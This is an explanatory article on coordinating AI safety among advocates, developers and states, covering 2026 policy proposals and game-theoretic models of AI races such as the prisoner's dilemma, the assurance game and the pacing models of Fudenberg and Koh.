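# Coordination on AI safety among advocates, developers and states

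## The parties, what they want, and why agreement is hard

Coordination on AI safety is the effort to get many independent decision-makers to build and release AI more carefully than each would alone. Advocates press for safety measures, developers build the systems, and states can compel or forbid action. A safety measure is any step that lowers the risk from AI at some disadvantage to whoever takes it, such as an extra month of testing or a legal limit on how fast the technology advances. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Nearly everyone involved says they want those risks to be small. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of rival companies agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, but that putting this into practice was harder.

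### Who decides

Developers have the most direct control. Frontier developers are the companies building the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want to earn revenue, stay at the front and, by their own account, make their systems safe. Each can decide on its own to test a model for longer, keep it off the market or delay training the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its general abilities.

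A company that waits loses weeks while its rivals keep working, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic by itself will try 14 days. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment, so competition may not explain the whole difference, but one would expect a company to choose a shorter wait when its rivals don't have to wait at all.

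Moving first may also influence competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top". Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so this is an account of his own company's influence. He also concedes that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

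Staff within a single developer also disagree. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. Lotz describes other Anthropic employees who expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei rejects.

A state can bind every developer on its territory, which no company can do. States want security and growth, and they do not want to fall behind one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and described a fear among policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China. The United States is divided over regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported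 that Republicans had followed President Trump in resisting new rules, and that Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, might pass some despite an unenthusiastic White House. California and New York have gone ahead with their own transparency laws. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Advocates include nonprofits, independent researchers and, increasingly, people inside the other two camps. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. Advocates can publish, campaign and draft bills, but they cannot compel anyone to act. They risk their credibility by moving first. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warned that Amodei's plan might let companies carry on dangerously with official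 approval, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. Advocates who endorse such a plan early lend it credibility and will find it harder to ask for more, but those who hold out may get nothing. Those who want action are split mainly over whether to settle for such a plan or hold out for more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, while others would accept a slower pace.

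Outside evaluators stand between these parties, testing models and checking companies' safety claims. They need access and enough independence for their findings to be trusted. Some, called embedded evaluators, have continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Evaluators can give warnings, but they cannot stop a release unless a contract or law gives them that power. As long as access depends on the developer's goodwill, an evaluator who insists on stricter terms than other evaluators do could lose it.

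### The measures, and whose consent each needs

Most of the measures under discussion in late 2026 appear in Amodei's five principles for legislation, in OpenAI's reply or in the work of advocates. The measures differ in how many parties have to agree to them.

| Measure | What it involves | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | A developer checks a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it | The developer's |
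| Risk assessment before training or internal use | The developer examines the dangers earlier, including those of models it may never sell | The developer's; a legislature's, to bind all developers |
| Outside testing with power to block | A public agency or licensed body tests the model, and the government can stop its release | A legislature's |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside the company | The developer's and the evaluator's; a legislature's, to bind all developers |
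| Waiting period | A new model stays out of research on its successors for a fixed time | The developer's, for its own models; a legislature's, for everyone's |
| Coordinated pause | When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, others stop related work too | Every participating developer's |
| Pacing | Capability development slows so that safety work and oversight can keep up | A government's, within its borders; several governments', beyond them |
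| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may build systems above a set level | A legislature's; other states', for it to hold worldwide |

California and New York have already written part of the table into law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and dangers. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out the scheme in which a failed test at one company leads its competitors to pause. Pacing is harder to define. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

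In the United States, a federal measure that needs the legislature's consent must pass both houses of Congress and be signed by the president, or win a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A developer can adopt several of the measures immediately, but that doesn't bind its rivals.

### Two developers, two games

Game theory gives a precise way to describe why agreement is hard. A game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that ranks a result for one party, where higher is better. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

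Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, can each hold back or race. Holding back means taking a costly safety measure in the expectation that the other will too. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whether or not safety work keeps up. In game theory terms, holding back is cooperation and racing is defection. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch holds back | Birch races |
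|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out a view it rejects, that a powerful country should hurry to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Only the order of the numbers matters to the argument. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Alder therefore does better by racing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gets them 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

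Trust does not help here. Even if Alder knew for certain that Birch would hold back, it would still race, because racing would bring it 4 and holding back only 3. The payoffs have to change. If the penalty for racing is greater than 1, holding back becomes the better choice against a rival that also holds back, because racing then brings less than 3. If the penalty is greater than 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The same thresholds apply to a reward for holding back.

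Even without a regulator, repeated dealings can keep developers from racing. Suppose each developer holds back until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. Racing then gains Alder 1 point today but loses it 1 point in every later round, so Alder does better by holding back if the chance of a further round is always above one half. This works only if Birch can see what Alder did and there are later rounds. People who favour racing often assume that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else, in which case there may be no next round in which to punish the winner.

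In a variant of this game, only the payoff for racing against a cautious rival changes. It falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the winner rushed and built a system it cannot control.

| Assurance game | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Alder now prefers to hold back if Birch holds back (3 against 2) and to race if Birch races (2 against 0). There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and the better one is stable without a fine. But Alder will hold back only if it is confident enough that Birch will too. If it puts the probability of that at *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2, so *p* must be above two thirds.

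How confident a state must be that its rival will refrain depends on the stakes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models two states deciding whether to build superintelligence. Each receives a payoff of 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. Refraining therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other state refrains exceeds one in nine. But fear of a rival can still lead a state to build. In the paper's example, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would refrain if it put the chance of its rival building below 10%.

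Much of the argument about racing is over which table fits the real world. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for the assurance game. It reasons that a technology powerful enough to defeat every rival army, which is the belief driving the race, is also powerful enough to provoke a preventive war, escape its makers' control or place a country in the hands of whoever runs the project, so a lone winner does badly. This reasoning is strongest for states, which would suffer those disasters themselves. A company keeps the profits of being first, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on outsiders, so the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma is more plausible for companies.

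Journalists and executives often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the evidence they give does not settle whether it is one. Axios, for instance, argues that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are true of both tables. The tables differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that the others had slowed.

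The type of game may also vary with the measure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. Some situations involve no dilemma. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so even jointly they have no reason for restraint. A reason arises when danger builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, so safety is the better joint choice only if the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%. Researchers use formal models of such races to study when competitors would hold back voluntarily.

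### Three reasons to say no

A party may refuse to slow down because of distrust, a conflict of interest or a different belief about the risk. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but they need very different remedies.

The parties' interests still conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts and expects promises to be kept. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules impose fixed costs that a large lab can spread over one family of models but that firms making many small custom models cannot afford. Ya Libnan contrasts this objection with advocates' long-standing worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. More evidence about the danger might narrow that dispute, but the rules would still impose costs on someone.

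Parties can also disagree about which agreement to make. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Similarly, two developers might both want a common safety standard but each favour the one closest to what it already does. Torges points out that an agreement of this kind enforces itself once made, since leaving it hurts the party that leaves. The difficulty is in reaching the agreement, while each side waits for the other to give way.

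People with different beliefs may want the same outcome. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects a full pause. Westover and Sheffield think approving models case by case will fail because nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, and a penalty or subsidy would not settle which of them is right, though a better science of testing might.

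Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not trust Anthropic to work for them. By his account, the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company backs it.

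A thought experiment helps to distinguish distrust, disagreement about the danger and conflicting interests. If a reluctant party would agree once it was certain the others would comply, distrust was the obstacle. If it would agree only if it also accepted the others' estimate of the danger, disagreement about the danger was an obstacle too. If it would refuse even then, it has a conflicting interest, and more meetings are unlikely to change its mind. Real refusals usually have all three causes, and a party with an interest in refusing has good reason to blame distrust.

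### Why more parties make it harder

When this problem involves more than two parties, it is generally called a collective action problem. All of them would be better off cooperating, but their separate interests keep them from doing so. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark applied the idea to AI companies in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). They wrote that developers cooperate by taking proper precautions, and can keep competing while they do.

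Askell's talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem* addressed the objection that companies in other industries compete without selling unsafe products, such as cars without brakes. Customers, courts and regulators normally make unsafe products expensive for the seller. Where those pressures are too weak, for example because outsiders know much less about the product than its maker does, competition can push spending on safety below the level that would be best for society.

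The 2019 paper lists five conditions that favour cooperation, and they correspond closely to the cells of the two tables. A larger shared benefit raises the payoff of 3 that both parties get by holding back. Lower exposure raises the 0 that a party gets by holding back alone. Lower advantage reduces the 4 that a party gets by racing alone, and a greater shared downside reduces the 2 that both get by racing. The fifth condition, trust, is the probability *p*.

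Trust becomes harder as the number of parties grows. If each party independently keeps its word with a probability of 90%, two parties both do so 81% of the time, and ten all do so only 35% of the time. For some dangers, one failure is enough. InfoCom reports Amodei's argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary promises can put the public at risk. Watching one another also takes more work, since two developers form one pair and ten form 45.

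Incentives to cooperate also weaken as the number of parties grows. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the work stops if he fails to do his part. Among a thousand neighbours, each can hope that the others will do it without him. A small AI company can likewise reason that its own restraint hardly changes the total risk, that it bears the full burden of that restraint, and that it benefits from the safety others provide whether or not it holds back.

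The rule has exceptions, usually where everyone must meet a condition to enter a market. Askell and her co-authors give the example of European rules on hazardous substances, which required electronics makers to switch to lead-free solder if they wanted to sell in the EU. The number of manufacturers mattered little, because none could undercut the others in that market by continuing to use lead. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can face a similar condition, but no such condition controls access to a downloadable model once its developer has released it.

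## When competing developers race and when they hold back

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, each made a single choice for a fixed payoff. Real developers decide how careful to be over months or years, with some idea of how far their competitors have got, and the danger changes as they go. Researchers have built models that include some of these features. The models help to work out which circumstances make restraint stable among self-interested developers, and which of those circumstances a policy could change, but they can't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do next.

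### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that other researchers later extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

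A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number *µ* reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is large, one team is usually too far ahead for giving up safety to change the winner. When *µ* is close to 0, the biggest risk-taker wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

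The outcome in between depends on what the teams know. Suppose that all capabilities are public, the enmity is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would choose 0.1 to overtake it, because a 10% chance of success is better than losing, which gets it nothing. The leader therefore lowers its level to 0.3, where the second team cannot overtake it while keeping any safety. The chance of disaster is then 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is very dangerous when the teams know it is close.

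If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk and strong ones can afford to be careful. If the teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level. They cut safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk of spoiling a win they would have had anyway. With *µ* at 2, the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive give these chances of disaster:

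| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the chance of disaster is 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

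The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge. Keeping capabilities private is safer than making them public when enmity is high, but making them public can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. They suggested merging teams, building trust between them and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret, though they noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

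### Keeping pace with safety

The teams in that model choose once, and the race ends when one of them wins. But AI companies sell one system while they develop the next, and they can respond to what their competitors do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is below racing speed and does not depend on what the firms do.

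There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives. At a constant hazard of 0.9 per unit of time, for instance, the firms have a 41% chance of avoiding a disaster for one unit. The hazard can rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, since existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

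Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm racing at full speed raises the growth rate of its own profit by 2 and lowers the growth rate of its rival's profit by 1. Future profits lose value at a discount rate of 3, and the safety threshold rises at a speed of 1/2.

In this example, the two firms, Alder and Birch, start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance exactly as fast as safety does, so each moves at half speed, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and there is no danger. The expected value of all future profits, as a multiple of the current rate of profit, is then 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. The effective hazard is 0.9, which means that racing forever from the threshold is worth as much as it would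 be under a constant hazard of 0.9. Racing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448.

Both firms would rather pace, but whether they will depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down, which is 0.5 here. If the hazard is below that, racing has a higher payoff than pacing, and either firm can secure the racing payoff by itself. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down and its rival does not. This is 1.0, half of the 2 the firm gets from its own progress, because a rival that keeps racing does it just as much harm as before.

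| Effective hazard | What is stable in the example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | The danger costs the firms less than the growth they would give up |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing | Holding back pays only if the rival does too |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing | A firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the return to a firm's own capability and *β* is the harm from its rival's. They differ by (1 − *g*)*β*, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress takes business from the other.

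"Stable" here means a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy from any position. The strategies depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold.

### Why both outcomes are stable

At an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region, neither Alder nor Birch wants to start a race. If both are pacing and Alder speeds up permanently, Birch sees this at once and speeds up too. Alder therefore never builds a lead, and it gets 0.3448 instead of the 0.40 it could have had.

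If Alder and Birch are already racing, neither can end the race alone. The danger depends on the frontier, and when the firms are level, Birch keeps advancing the frontier even if Alder slows down, so Alder faces the same risk and earns less. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that held back forever while its rival raced would get a payoff of only 0.26.

A firm with a lead has more influence because it is the frontier, but it may still choose to race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces, the rival takes 0.2 units of time to catch up, and there is no danger during that time. The leader's profit stays flat because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has lost its lead and must race too. Pacing first and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader,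 while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so it does not slow down.

But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. This is the assurance problem again, but the leader needs less confidence in its rival. In the simple assurance game, Alder had to be more than two thirds sure that Birch would hold back before it would do the same. Here a leader gains on average by slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace after catching up. The leader loses little by finding out, because it can watch what the rival does and resume racing if necessary.

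The firms can also threaten, as in the repeated game, to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is never above the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing. They also find that history-dependent deals are not always safer. For some values of the model, though not those of the example, firms can do better by taking turns to develop dangerously than by pacing, so the best deal for the firms need not be the safest for everyone else.

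Pacing also has to start early. If capabilities are already well above the safety threshold, the firms would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, exposed to the danger of their existing models. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms with equal capabilities would pause only if they were within about 0.06 units of the threshold. If they were further above it, they would race even under the strategy that supports pacing, because firms that care only about profit would rather accept the risk of racing than wait.

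Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher, or firms care more about the future. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, raising the speed of safety research from 0.50 to just over 0.55 brings the upper cutoff below 0.9, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises gently with distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms stay close to the threshold for a long time.

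All these numbers are illustrative. Fudenberg and Koh chose the hazard in the example to lie between the cutoffs, and nobody has measured the hazard for real AI systems.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the version described so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, companies work on new models for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and it earns no profit and creates no danger.

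A firm that secretly stops pacing moves at speed 1 while its rival still moves at *g*. If the rival finds out after a lag of *L*, the firm has built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are at full speed. The cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag increases the lead and makes cheating more tempting.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.3448 when there is no lag and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.40. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61 units, which gives the cheater a lead of about 0.30. The threat of a race is enough to deter both firms from cheating only if the lag is shorter than this critical value.

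That is a long lag for this example, since at a discount rate of 3, a profit 0.61 units away is worth only 16% of the same profit today. But the critical lag shrinks quickly as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff, and at a hazard of 0.6 it is only about 0.09. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, while above the upper cutoff it can survive a lag of any length. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

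The assumption that a hidden AI model is harmless is questionable, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research, where it might cause an accident or speed up work on the next model. Early accidents would make cheating less attractive, while faster research would make it more attractive. The formula leaves out both effects, so the critical lag could be longer or shorter than it implies.

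Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag between making progress and revealing it.

### When it is dangerous to know about rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors find that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. In both models a disaster hurts every competitor, so this does not explain the different results.

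The difference is partly in what developers learn about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their competitors are, and a team that finds a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether their competitor is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to what their competitor does. Information about a rival's conduct can support a threat only if there is time left to carry it out. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can't use threats, and information only shows them how hard they need to compete.

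Armstrong's result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology. It adds a parameter, decisiveness, that determines how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

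They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, this happens above a decisiveness of 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, because cutting safety then gains too little to be worth the risk, even in a close race. Knowing no one's capability, including one's own, remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

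Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. Soviet leaders made exaggerated claims about their arsenal without proving them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the space race to illustrate the opposite effect, since the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and made it hurry. They chose both cases to illustrate the model, so neither tests it.

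Disclosure can make it easier or harder for AI companies to hold back, depending on what it reveals. Checks that confirm a developer is keeping to an agreed pace should make restraint easier, while a published ranking that shows two developers nearly tied could make it harder, at least where a small lead is likely to decide the outcome. In practice, the same measurements may reveal both whether a developer is keeping to the agreed pace and how close its competitors are.

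In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop developing but can never start again. Only advancing the frontier creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would want to stop if its rival were not advancing. If the news arrives very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

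At intermediate speeds, each firm would prefer that the other stop first. If a firm also suspects that its rival may never stop, faster news means it loses less by waiting to see whether the rival does. When trust is moderate, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it. This happens because stopping is irreversible, whereas a developer that can resume training after a pause risks less by stopping first.

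### Many developers, with penalties and rewards

Models of two firms assume that each calculates its best response exactly. In a larger industry, it may be more realistic to assume that developers copy whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through such copying. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a population of 100 developers who race against one another in pairs.

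A race takes about 100 rounds of progress. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and spends a small amount each round on precautions, while an unsafe one spends nothing on them and moves faster, for example at 1.5. The prize at the end is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster, in which case it loses everything and its competitor is unaffected.

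If the prize is worth 1 per round at normal speed, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets it sooner, which is worth 1.5 if there is no disaster, and the safe developer gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each if there is no disaster. So developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe once *p* is above 0.33, but imitation favours safety only once *p* is above 0.78.

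Han and colleagues call the range between those values the dilemma zone. Developers there would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads as they copy one another. The zone includes both games that Alder and Birch played, the prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below two thirds and the assurance game when it is higher. Even in the assurance game, a safe developer loses so much when it meets an unsafe competitor that unsafe behaviour still spreads if *p* is below 0.78.

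Reciprocity hardly changed the outcome when Han and his co-authors added developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat of future racing sustains cooperation because profits continue for as long as there is no disaster. But when one large prize goes to whoever finishes first, retaliation comes too late to matter.

Han and his co-authors then let safe developers penalise unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. This also slows the punisher. In the dilemma zone, strong penalties work even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. If a penalty brings both developers to a standstill, safe developers who punish gain the advantage throughout the zone.

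Rewards, where one safe developer helps another go faster, are harder to make work. The recipient must gain more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, developers who give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones once *p* is above 0.44, well below the usual threshold of 0.78. But few developers keep giving rewards, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none does even better.

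When the risk is below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and strong penalties that are easy to impose suppress progress that would have benefited them all. Rewards don't have this drawback, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unclear and penalties when it is known to be high.

This advice depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, the harm falls on the developer that took the risk, and "better for the group" means better for the developers only. If an accident also hurts the public, fast and unsafe development is worth less to society than the model implies, and penalties that look excessive in the model may be justified.

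Real industries are also less uniform than a model in which any developer may race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same race on networks. The amount of unsafe development hardly changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of competitors. There was much less of it on networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. The researchers infer that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of well-connected companies.

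### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The three-region result assumes two firms, but the AI industry has more. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the frontier, so one racing firm is enough to create it even if every other firm holds back. An agreement between two leading firms therefore works only if the others are far behind or join in.

Agreement can still be possible among more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the frontier in *Racing to Ruin* still holds in that case, provided that all the firms see one another stop immediately. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last firm left would want to stop too. The argument becomes less convincing with every firm added, because each must trust the reasoning of all those that would stop after it.

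Firms may also be able to trade safety for speed, which Fudenberg and Koh rule out by assuming that the safety threshold rises by itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between the two. When the same total resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. The researchers also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose from it.

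In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. A cap on each firm's spending might therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. They find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and cautious public competitors can each help in some circumstances.

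Fudenberg and Koh also make the doubtful assumption that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. That would be true of human extinction, and perhaps of an accident so bad that governments closed the industry. But a serious cyberattack might do enormous harm to other people and leave the companies in business. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9 but only half of all disasters would end the firms' profits. The firms would then act as if the hazard were 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, and pacing would no longer be stable. Legal liability raises the hazard that firms act on, because it makes them pay for harm to others.

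Companies may also care about more than profit. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join. "I think so," he answered, in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei said that he would prefer that too, and that the hard part was an enforceable agreement.

Those answers fit an assurance game, but they are weak evidence for one because nobody could offer the assurance, so neither man risked anything by answering as he did. If executives do care about harm to the public, pacing is easier to sustain than the model predicts. Executives who want to be first for its own sake, or who dread a particular rival's success, behave more like Armstrong's teams at high enmity.

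### When developers disagree about the danger

The most serious objection is that the firms modelled in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know the hazard and agree on it, whereas real developers have no accepted way to measure it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reflects this uncertainty by letting readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

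Disagreement can undo the result even when one firm is right about the danger. Suppose Alder puts the hazard at 0.9, Birch puts it at 0.4, and each knows the other's estimate. By Birch's estimate, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.4), or 0.417, and pacing is worth 0.40, so Birch races whatever Alder does. Alder would much prefer that both paced. But pacing against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.0, and Alder puts it at 0.9, so Alder races too.

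A higher estimate of the hazard would not help Alder much. Even if Alder put it at 1.2, it could make the world safer only while it was in the lead, because Birch would set the frontier once it caught up. The lowest estimate among the developers able to reach the frontier therefore determines the outcome.

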